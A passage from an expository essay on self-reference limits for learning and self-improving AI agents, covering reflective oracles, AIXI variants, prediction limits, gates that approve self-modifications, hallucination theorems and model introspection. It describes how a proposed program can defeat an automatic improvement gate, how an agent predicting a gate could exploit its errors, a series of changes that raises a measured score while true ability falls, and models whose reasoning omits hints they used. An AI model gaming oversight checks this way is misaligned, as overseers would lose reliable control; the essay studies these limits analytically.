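(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2,

which here is 0.375. It asks whether this is above 0.5 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. It needs only one question, so it can't get caught in an endless loop, even if the utilities depend on what other agents of the same kind will do.

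In Matching Pennies, the oracle makes both players choose heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, even a bad one, some oracle leads to it. If two agents play the two-button game, each pressing once, then red for both is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to green while the other pressed red would get nothing. Under some oracles, the agents therefore predict each other perfectly and both press red.

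### Learning about such a world

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict a world it already has a description of. An agent that has to learn what its world is like must give the true world some probability from the start, a condition called a "grain of truth". Its predictions then converge to the truth as it observes more.

This is difficult when the world contains similar learners. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard model of an ideal learner, considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a program can generate. It gives simpler environments higher probability and plans the best actions. But AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it gives no probability to a world that contains another AIXI. Adding the missing agents one at a time doesn't help. If one agent adds its opponent's strategy to its hypotheses, its own best strategy may change. The opponent then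 has to add that new strategy, which may change its own strategy in turn.

Giving the agents and their environments access to the same reflective oracle solves this, because the resulting class of strategies contains the best responses to it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses this method but notes that it is hard to see why different agents should all use the same oracle. The assumption is much more natural for an agent that is only predicting itself.

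A more direct approach is to have one universal predictor learn the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that this can fail in an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the total probability the predictor gives to the correct observations falls to zero, although a person would see the rule almost at once. If the predictor rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment of this kind. The failure also requires an adversary to pick the actions, and an agent that chose its own might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, but point out that because it has unlimited computing power, it is unclear how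 it would treat its own improvement.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single predictor for actions and observations, and introduces a new oracle that programs can query for the universal predictor's own predictions of what comes next. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign outputs to programs that never halt. But all agents have to share the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

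Such an agent treats its own actions as part of the world, so it can learn about other agents from what it does. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple worlds always produces some such connections, because a world in which two agents share code has a shorter description. An agent that treated its own green press as strong evidence about its other press would also avoid the red-button trap.

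Even perfect predictions don't guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their agents approach a state in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that wrongly believes that opening a second valve would break the pump will never open it, so it will never observe anything that contradicts this belief.

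Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies even more directly on its future decisions. It plans only one action ahead and assumes that it will then act as it predicts. To prove that it eventually acts as well as an agent that plans everything, Catt and colleagues needed an extra condition. Roughly, an unusual action must not lead to situations in which the agent's later choices would be much worse than usual. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for the universal predictors they study. They can prove their result without this condition if the agent plans further ahead over time, so that it relies less and less on its predicted choices.

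### Would a fixed learning rule make this unnecessary?

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by never letting the agent change its learning rule. Designers would choose a general learning algorithm and try to show that whatever it learns will have the properties they want. The system could still become very capable without ever having to approve a new learning rule. Deep learning already works roughly like this, since programmers write the training procedure and training changes only the numbers inside the network.

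Demski replies that the designers don't know what algorithm such training produces, so they can't rule out that the trained system contains something that acts as an agent and has its own preferences about self-improvement. A proof of what the learning rule eventually converges to wouldn't rule this out either, because interesting systems would take too long to converge. Defenders of the fixed rule can answer that a good enough guarantee would show that any such agent is too limited to improve itself. That is correct, but the approach then depends on a guarantee that would be very hard to get.

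A fixed learning rule also leaves open some questions about decisions. A system that can't change how it learns may still be able to write another program or bind itself to a promise, and it would have a reason to do so before Omega flips the coin. Demski and colleagues also want to apply their theory to whether an AI system would interfere with people trying to modify it or shut it down, a question that arises even if the system never modifies itself.

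The objection is stronger against the older research on proofs. Demski has lost interest in that approach because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and need less suspicious constructions. He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and will keep them, than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

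## What do self-reference arguments still rule out for any learning program?

Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that learns instead of proving theorems, but the halting argument does, because the agent is still a program. The halting argument is a diagonal argument, which uses a procedure to construct a case in which that procedure fails. Similar arguments apply to programs that predict, search, answer questions or approve changes to an agent, whether or not they use a proof system.

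### A sequence for every predictor

Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal rule of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short modern version in *Solomonoff Induction*. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. If the predictor is a program that always gives an answer, we can build a sequence by running it at every step and choosing a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most 0.5. The predictor never learns this sequence, however many symbols it sees. Yet a program generates the sequence, so another predictor that contains this program gets every symbol right.

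For example, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 by adding 1 to the number of 1s so far and dividing by the number of symbols so far plus 2. If we choose 1 whenever the rule makes both symbols equally likely, the construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Laplace's rule never gives the next symbol more than a 50 percent chance, even though the pattern is obvious. A better predictor would learn to predict this sequence, but the same construction applied to that predictor would produce a more complicated sequence that it fails to predict.

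Only a predictor that isn't computable can learn every computable sequence. One that does averages the predictions of all computable predictors, starting with some weight for each and shifting weight towards those that do well. Suppose a predictor's loss is 1 bit when it gives the actual symbol a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and so on. On any sequence of any length, the average's total loss is then at most 10 bits more than that of a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1024. But no program can calculate the average, because no program can list exactly those predictors that always give an answer.

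A logical inductor has the same problem with the sentence Qₙ, which is true if the inductor's probability for Qₙ on day n is below 0.5. Every day, that probability is about 0.5 away from the sentence's truth value (0 or 1).

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that a fairly simple program can't even learn all fairly simple sequences. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

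The program that generates Putnam's sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor that fails on it. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg describes such a predictor, which stores the number of programs of at most n bits that produce symbols forever. It runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol using one whose output matches the sequence so far.

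If n is large, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n. Suppose a consistent formal system proved it for some predictor and an n of one million. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found such a theorem, and print the predictor. That program would need only the axioms, a search routine and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. But any such predictor must have a complexity of about a million, so no short program can print it. Legg estimates that proofs become impossible once n is around 1,000, which corresponds to programs of only 125 bytes. He concludes that beyond some point, people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

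This conclusion depends on requiring a learner to predict sequences that take an extremely long time to compute, which no real learner needs to do. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol from the first program, in a fixed order, that matches the sequence so far. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that this predictor fails to learn, but that sequence takes longer to compute than the 2ⁿ-step limit allows.

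The short predictor is useless in practice, since after 300 symbols it would have to run about 2³⁰¹ programs. But it shows that computing time matters more than complexity here. A predictor can in principle learn everything that takes much less time to compute than its own predictions, but not everything that takes about as long, because generating the next symbol of Putnam's sequence takes hardly longer than running the predictor once. In Matching Pennies, an opponent that knows the predictor's program and has slightly more time can always make the choice to which the predictor assigns a lower probability.

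### Questions a learner can't settle even in the end

Putnam's sequence makes a predictor wrong at every step. A learner of mathematics also fails on some questions, even though its task seems easier because it can change its mind as often as it likes before settling on an answer. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed this in 2013, and MIRI released the result as a report in 2014.

It would be natural for a learner to become certain of a true general statement, such as "this program never halts", after confirming enough cases. A program can check each case of this statement by running the program in question for a given number of steps. Sawin and Demski proved that if a program's probabilities approach 1 for every true statement of this kind, and are coherent in certain ways, they approach arbitrarily low values for some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where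 a program can check the condition for any given x and y. An example of this form is "this program halts on every input", which means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has halted.

Suppose a program p runs forever on some input. The learner becomes certain of this, so its probability for "p halts on every input" approaches 0. Now suppose that whenever such a statement was true, the learner's probability for it approached a limit of at least 1 percent. We could then guess whether the statement is true by answering "yes" when the current probability is above 0.5 percent and "no" otherwise. For every program, the guesses would eventually be right and stay right.

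No program can guess this well. For any guesser, there is a program q that, on input x, simulates the guesser's guesses about q and halts if the guess is "no" on some day after day x. If the guesser settles on "yes", q never halts on large enough inputs, so the right answer is "no". If the guesser settles on "no", q halts on every input, so the right answer is "yes".

The result means that no learning method a self-improving agent could use will settle on the right answer to "will this successor respond to every request?" for every possible successor. The question may still be easy for most successors that anyone would want to build.

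### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

An agent that improves itself has to decide which changes to keep. A gate is an automatic procedure that makes this decision, such as a set of tests or a second model that reviews the first one's work. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a gate could always be right.

They treat agents as programs. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A new program is an improvement if it scores higher than the old one. No gate that always halts can accept every improvement and nothing else. To see why, let the old program p output 0, so it scores 0. The new program q does the following.

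1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts the proposal, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects the proposal, q outputs 1.

The gate is wrong either way, because q is no better than p if the gate accepts it and is an improvement if the gate rejects it. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way, much as the diagonal lemma does for sentences. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided some program scores higher than another.

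Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. They also show that an easier task is impossible. Instead of judging every proposal, a searcher only has to find one improvement if a generator of proposals offers any, and it may read the generator's code. Let the generator's first proposal be a program that runs the searcher, outputs 0 if the searcher picks that proposal, and outputs 1 if it doesn't. Let all the other proposals be copies of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, that program is no better than p. If it picks a copy of p or nothing, the first proposal is an improvement and the searcher has missed it.

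A gate can't avoid this limit by using randomness. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, accepts each improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. An ordinary program could then try every possible series of coin tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts a proposal, and accept the proposal if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would always be right, but no such program exists, so the gate can't exist either.

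Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. The proposer may also learn to predict a hidden gate from which proposals the gate has accepted and rejected. If the gate remembers earlier proposals, then for each state its memory can be in, some program defeats it. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't avoid the problem, because a single program can simulate them all.

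The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that asks a person, because Moser and colleagues don't model people as programs. They see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the automatic process. That is sensible, but their argument gives no reason to think a person would be right about every program.

### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by changing the score. A program's time-limited score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. If there are finitely many proposals, and each takes a limited time to generate, the searcher can run them all. With a limit of a million steps and 20 proposals, running the old program and all the new ones takes at most 21 million steps. The searcher returns the first program with a higher time-limited score than the old one, or reports that there is none. Any program it picks is therefore better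 by this score, and it always finds an improvement if the proposals include one.

The diagonal argument fails because q has to run the searcher before it can do the opposite of what the searcher decides. The searcher spends up to a million steps on q and more on the other programs, so q can't run the searcher and still answer within a million steps. q's time-limited score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it. The short predictor that Legg described is safe from Putnam's sequence for the same reason.

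If q ran for long enough, it would find that the searcher had rejected it and would output 1. The searcher would therefore have missed an improvement by the original score. The guarantee holds only for the time-limited score. The time limits can differ between proposals, but the gate must be able to calculate them in advance.

The result extends to agents that act in an environment for a fixed number of steps. It requires finitely many actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time per step, and probabilities and rewards that are computable rational numbers. If the rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether one agent's expected reward is higher than another's or exactly equal. A gate can then accept only agents it finds to be better by some minimum amount.

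### A rising score and a worsening agent

The guarantee also covers only one change at a time. Moser and colleagues describe a series of changes, each of which raises the program's time-limited score but lowers the score it would get with no limit. Suppose a program gets one point for each of ten tasks on which it outputs 1. The first version gets all ten right but answers just after the time limit. Each new version answers one more task correctly and immediately, gets one more of the others wrong, and is still slow on the rest.

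| Version | Right, in time | Right, but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that evaluates the measured score without error accepts all five changes. The measured score rises from 0 to 5, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate, so this failure does not depend on the diagonal argument.

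If late answers are useless, the measured score is the better guide and the agent has improved, but if they are worth as much as prompt ones, the agent has lost half its ability. In this example, a single test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running such tests occasionally. But for any limit fixed in advance, there is a similar series of programs that wait a little longer. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

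### What a proof-checking gate must miss

A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful gate, like the one in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the new program is better. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a bad change, but it must miss infinitely many improvements.

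Suppose the old program searches for a proof of a contradiction in T and outputs 1 if it finds one. The new program outputs 1 immediately. If T is consistent, the old program searches forever and scores 0, so the new program is an improvement. But a proof of this in T would also prove that T is consistent, which T can't prove. A gate that requires a proof of improvement in T therefore rejects the new program.

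A stronger theory could prove this case but would miss others. A program can list every change that a proof-checking gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. If the list included every improvement, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To find out whether a program r halts, we would compare an old program that runs r and then outputs 1 with a new program that outputs 1 immediately. The new program is an improvement exactly if r never halts. We could therefore run r and search the list at the same time until either r halted or the change appeared on the list. The gate must in fact miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the list by hand.

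This differs from the Löbian obstacle because the gate already has the proof. The improvements it must miss are also unusual, because they involve an old program whose failure the gate's theory cannot prove. If the score had a time limit, a finite calculation would settle every such case, although the proof might be very long.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

A gate has to accept or reject, but a system that answers questions can also answer "don't know." A halting checker with that option avoids the usual contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025, revised 2026) found a drawback to this option in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They use the following definitions.

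- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. If its answers are partly random, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be right.
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. Their reasons may be proofs, tests or anything else.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

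One self-reference argument proves that a system that is accurate and trusted by some people can't reason at human level. One of the tasks it uses is deciding whether a program halts on every input. For any system A, the proof constructs a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run of A. G checks whether the record is a genuine run in which A concludes that P halts on every input. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from what P returns.

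If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P halts on every input. But A can never conclude that G halts on every input. If it did, we could give G its own program and the record of A's run, and G would have to return something different from what it returns. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and reach the conclusion that A can't, that G halts on every input.

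These people's advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate. A may well be able to work out that *if* it is accurate, then G halts, just as a formal system proves that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. But if A also assumed that it is accurate and answered that G halts, G would run forever when given the record of that answer, and the answer would be wrong. If the people trust A only because it has done well on tests, their "proof" that G halts is no more certain than the evidence from those tests.

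The theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from Lucas's argument and Roger Penrose's later version of it. A second machine that assumed A to be accurate could solve the same problem. Training A to recognise G as a special case would produce a new system with a new G.

A version with a time limit applies to systems with limited computing power. For any number of steps T, there is a program that runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within T steps, and halts only if A outputs "no". If A output "no" in noticeably fewer than T steps, the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know", and the program doesn't halt within T steps. Someone who trusts A can show in a few lines that the program won't halt in time, even if T is a trillion. Panigrahy and Sharan prove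 similar results for planning, finding routes through large networks, and checking whether a program will do something harmful.

The argument so far assumes a system that is never wrong. A system whose only mistake was to answer that G halts would not be accurate by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, although it might be better than any person at every task anyone cares about. They also consider a looser standard, under which the probability that the system answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. They show that any system that meets this standard and always halts must decline to answer about some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

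But the looser standard still has to hold for every program, while calibration in the usual sense concerns only averages over many cases. A logical inductor can be calibrated in this sense on the sentences Qₙ even though it is far from the truth about each one. These theorems therefore don't apply to an agent that trusts itself only on average.

### From the worst case to the ordinary case

Each of these theorems describes at least one case in which a program fails, but doesn't show whether such cases ever come up. Researchers have argued about that in connection with hallucinations, the false or nonsensical statements that language models present as fact.

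Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that turns one string of text into another. They assume a "ground truth" function that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and count a model as hallucinating if its output ever differs from the correct one. They show that for any computable model, there is a computable ground truth for which the model is wrong on infinitely many inputs at every stage of its training.

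The proof defines the ground truth as a function whose answers differ from the model's. If the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the correct answer according to this function may be any string except "Paris". The theorem therefore shows that no model would be right in every imaginable world, but not that a model must make mistakes about the actual world. Xu and colleagues try to extend the result to the actual world by treating their formal world as part of it. That isn't enough, because the function the model gets wrong may have nothing to do with real facts. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function gives another answer.

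The 2025 survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* draws practical conclusions directly from the theorem, on the grounds that real language models are computable. The theorem does apply to them, but it implies only that for each real model there is some ground truth that the model gets wrong.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. They prove a stronger version in which a single ground truth can make every computable model wrong on infinitely many inputs, even when questions may have several acceptable answers, including "this can be neither proved nor disproved". They also prove that the *probability* of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes if developers have enough good training data, a suitable algorithm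 and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be.

Both results can be true because infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose a model is wrong about every question longer than 10,000 characters and right about all the others. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a million is that long, it makes one mistake per million questions. The same is true of any cutoff, and a program could in principle store the right answer to every question up to that length.

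Suzuki and colleagues are right that a diagonal argument doesn't show how often a model will be wrong, but their own guarantee is also far from practical. They assume nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so the answer to one question needn't provide any information about the answer to another. The training data may therefore have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. People will ask very few of these, but a useful model has to answer many questions that nobody has asked before, and how well it does so depends on regularities that neither theorem covers. Statistical arguments are more informative about this. Xu and colleagues cite one by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which gives a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models even when the training data contain no errors.

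A low probability of failure is reassuring only if nothing selects for failures. A self-improving agent may select for them, because it tries many changes and keeps those that pass the gate. Suppose one proposal in ten million is a real improvement, and the gate accepts every real improvement but also one in a million of the others. Out of ten million proposals, it will accept about one real improvement and ten mistakes. If the agent can also predict what the gate will accept, it may find such mistakes much faster, and programs like q, which would almost never occur by chance, could become common.

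### Claims about all time

Some papers apply the classical theorems to AI systems much more loosely. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that an agent can't work out in general how far ahead its own predictions will be accurate. Part of the argument is that the agent may be unable to verify that its predictions stay close to the truth for all starting points and all times. Ganguly appeals here to Gödel's second theorem, noting that this claim begins with "for all", like the statement that a system is consistent.

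Many statements about all time have short proofs. Suppose a water tank loses half its water every hour, and an agent predicts the level by halving its last prediction and rounding to the nearest litre. Each hour, any earlier error is halved and the rounding adds at most half a litre. If the error is at most one litre now, it will therefore never exceed one litre, and Peano arithmetic can easily prove this by induction. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system can't prove one particular universal statement, that none of its proofs ends in a contradiction, or any statement that would imply it. To show that a system can't prove some other statement, one has to derive the system's consistency from that statement or give a separate diagonal argument.

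Ganguly is mainly interested in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Predictions there don't stay accurate forever because of this growth, rather than any limit from logic. The paper gives a formula for the time after which predictions fail. If an error of one millimetre doubles every day and the agent can tolerate an error of one kilometre, its predictions will be useful for about 20 days. An agent that knows how fast errors grow can do this calculation itself. No program can find the answer for every possible environment, but that follows from the halting problem and doesn't show how hard any particular environment is.

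*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, their probabilities, a performance measure and a budget of time and other resources. Majumdar argues, in the style of Rice's theorem, that no program can certify exactly which agents meet this definition, and concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an agent certifying its own general intelligence. But Rice's theorem doesn't apply to what a program does within a fixed time, and the definition includes a time limit, so the argument needs something else that is unlimited, such as an infinite set of tasks.

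Even then, an agent doesn't need an infallible certificate. If it tried 1,000 tasks chosen at random according to their probabilities, it could estimate its success rate to within about three percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The estimate would be of little use if the tasks later changed, as Majumdar emphasises, but that is a problem of sampling rather than of self-reference.

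## Do trained neural networks meet the theorems' assumptions?

In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed, Turing discussed an objection to intelligent machines that rests on theorems like his own. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. A machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician can keep looking for new methods of proof. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and that we should allow the machine some wrong answers too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He said the theorems show almost exactly this, but don't show how intelligent a fallible machine can be.

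He gave an example in a report the next year. As a schoolboy, Carl Friedrich Gauss supposedly added 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54 at a glance, because he saw that the numbers rise in equal steps and knew a shortcut. Suppose his teacher had then set 23 + 34 + 45 + ... + 100 + 112 + 122 + ... + 199. These numbers rise in steps of 11, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might have missed the exception and used his shortcut, which gives 1,887 instead of the correct 1,888. A less gifted pupil who added the numbers one by one would probably have got it right.

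Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply only to systems that meet certain assumptions, and a trained neural network may not meet them. Fallible programs still have limits, though. For example, the argument that every predictor fails on some sequence applies to fallible predictors too.

### Four assumptions

The first assumption is a fixed set of axioms that a program can recognise. Neither a language model nor an agent built on one has a list of statements from which it derives all the others. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed rule for calculating with them. The model uses these to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly, keeps notes and uses tools.

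The second assumption is consistency, which a language model may violate by accepting a statement in one conversation and its negation in another. In a formal system, a single contradiction would make every sentence provable, but a model that contradicts itself about the length of a river still won't agree that 0 = 1. The contradiction doesn't lead it to accept everything because it also fails the third assumption, closure under deduction, which requires a system to accept everything that follows from what it accepts. A model can accept every axiom of PA and still be wrong about many of PA's theorems.

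The fourth assumption is that the system knows about its own proofs. Löb's proof needs a system that can prove □φ whenever it proves φ, and can prove that it has this property. A believer would similarly have to know what it believes. Models often lack information about why they gave an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. When models used the hints, their written reasoning mentioned them only a minority of the time.

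| | Exact prover | Logical inductor | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed axioms | Yes | Only in the theorem prover it learns from | No explicit list |
| Consistency | Yes, if its axioms are consistent | In the limit | No |
| Closure under deduction | Yes, given unlimited time | In the limit | No |
| Knowledge of its own proofs or beliefs | Yes | Yes, with an error that shrinks over time | Unreliable |
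| Can it endorse its own reasoning? | Only where it already has the conclusion | Yes, on average and in the long run | Yes, but it may be wrong to |

J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines, but even he accepted that mathematics alone can't settle such questions. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) grants his critic Paul Benacerraf that the argument also needs philosophical premises, some about what it is to be a machine.

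### Is a network with fixed weights a formal system after all?

There is a good argument that Gödel's theorems can apply to a network even without a list of its axioms. A network with fixed weights is a program, and a second program could put every possible question to it and list every sentence it asserts. William Craig showed in 1953 that if a program can list a theory's theorems, the theory has axioms that a program can recognise. Each axiom repeats a sentence as many times as its place on the list. If φ is third, for example, the axiom is "φ and φ and φ". To check a candidate axiom, a program counts the copies and runs the list to that place to see whether the sentence there matches. So if the network's assertions are consistent, include enough arithmetic and are closed under deduction, Gödel's theorems apply to them.

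This is correct, but a real model can't satisfy all of those conditions. Models usually choose each piece of text at random, and almost any piece has some chance of being chosen, so a model might assert nearly any sentence and might also assert its negation. We can get definite answers by switching off the random choice, asking "Is φ true?" for each φ, and limiting how long the model may reason. We'll say the model accepts φ if it answers "yes", and suppose it accepts the axioms of the weak arithmetic Q. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the model does not accept D".

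- Suppose the model accepts D. Its run is a finite calculation, so Q proves that the model accepts D, and therefore refutes D. If the accepted sentences were closed under deduction, they would include both D and its negation.
- Suppose the model does not accept D. Then Q proves that the model does not accept D, and therefore proves D. So D follows from sentences the model accepts, but the model does not accept it.

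In the first case the accepted sentences are either inconsistent or not closed under deduction, and in the second they are not closed. The argument applies to any program that accepts Q and always answers in a limited time. For an actual language model, D would have to describe the model, including its billions of weights, which is far more text than the model can read. The model therefore wouldn't accept D, and the second case would apply.

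A defender of the argument could apply the theorems to the model's implicit commitments, meaning everything that follows from the sentences it accepts, because that set is closed under deduction by definition. But if the model accepts any contradiction, the set contains every sentence and provides no information about the model. If the accepted sentences are consistent, Gödel's theorem limits what follows from them, but doesn't prevent the model from accepting something that doesn't follow. A model that accepts the axioms of PA can also accept that PA is consistent, or that most of its own mathematical conclusions are true, though no theorem guarantees that it is right.

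### Answers that can change

If an agent had unlimited time and corrected every contradiction it found, the theorems would apply to its final beliefs as long as a program could list them. But an agent that can always change its mind may have final beliefs that no program can list.

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times and don't have to announce when they have finished, so "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". Such a procedure can solve the halting problem. It answers "no", runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program halts. Its last answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once. But if the program runs forever, no one can ever tell that "no" is final.

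He proved that these procedures settle exactly the questions whose "yes" and "no" answers can each be written in the form "there is an x such that for every y ...", where a program can check the rest. These include questions about membership in some sets that no program can list, such as the set of programs that never halt.

An agent can use the same method to form beliefs about arithmetic. It goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, starting with "PA is consistent". It accepts each sentence unless it has found a contradiction between that sentence, PA and the sentences it has already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. It never stops searching for contradictions, and whenever it finds one, it reconsiders the later sentences. Once its earlier answers have settled, the next answer can change only once more, so every answer eventually settles. If PA and the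 statement of its consistency are consistent together, the agent's final beliefs include both and are consistent, complete and closed under deduction. By Gödel's first theorem, no program could list such a theory, so the agent can reach it only because it never knows which of its beliefs are final.

Some of these final beliefs are false, since by Tarski's theorem no method of this kind gets every sentence of arithmetic right. For example, if the list had started with "PA is inconsistent", the agent would have accepted that forever, because PA can't refute it. The agent also always has at least one false belief about its own final beliefs. Let E be a sentence equivalent to "the agent will not settle on E". If the agent settles on E, it also believes that it won't settle on E. If it settles on the negation of E, it believes that it will settle on E. This false belief doesn't prevent the agent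 from believing that PA is consistent.

Real agents have limited time, so they have only the beliefs they've formed so far. The procedure shows that fixed code and consistent final beliefs aren't enough for Gödel's first theorem to apply.

### Which logics of belief survive self-reference?

Löb's theorem could still apply to an agent whose beliefs no program can list, if the agent satisfies the derivability conditions for some other reason. Standard logics of knowledge and belief assume most of these conditions. Self-reference makes S4, S5 and KD45 inconsistent, and Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same flaw in a system that Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann published in 1988 to combine knowledge and belief. In their system, an agent believes, for any statement, that if it believes the statement, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes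 every statement.

Ahrenbach blames the problem on introspection. With positive introspection, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. With negative introspection, an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not. The proof of Löb's theorem uses positive introspection, which follows from negative introspection in some logics of belief.

His two replacement logics drop both kinds, for knowledge as well as belief, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Each adds a weaker condition instead. In the first logic, an agent believes φ only if it does not *believe* that it doesn't know φ, and the second logic changes "believe" to *know*. Even this second, weaker condition is demanding for a learner, because someone may believe that it will rain tomorrow while knowing that they don't know it will, since they have only a forecast.

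The replacements avoid Löb's theorem, but self-reference can still lead them to a contradiction. Both keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that it knows every theorem. Applied to the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", these are enough to produce the paradox of Kaplan and Montague, which doesn't use introspection.

The rules for belief alone remain consistent, which follows from Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's 1987 work on theories of truth. These rules require the agent to believe every theorem and never to believe a contradiction, but they don't require it to believe that its beliefs are true.

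### How well can models predict and observe themselves?

Experiments give some idea of how much language models can introspect. Many of these experiments test whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer can't get from its behaviour.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in response to hypothetical prompts, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model did better. In one comparison, it was right nearly half the time, and the second was right about a third of the time. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also reports that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training it to explain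 another model.

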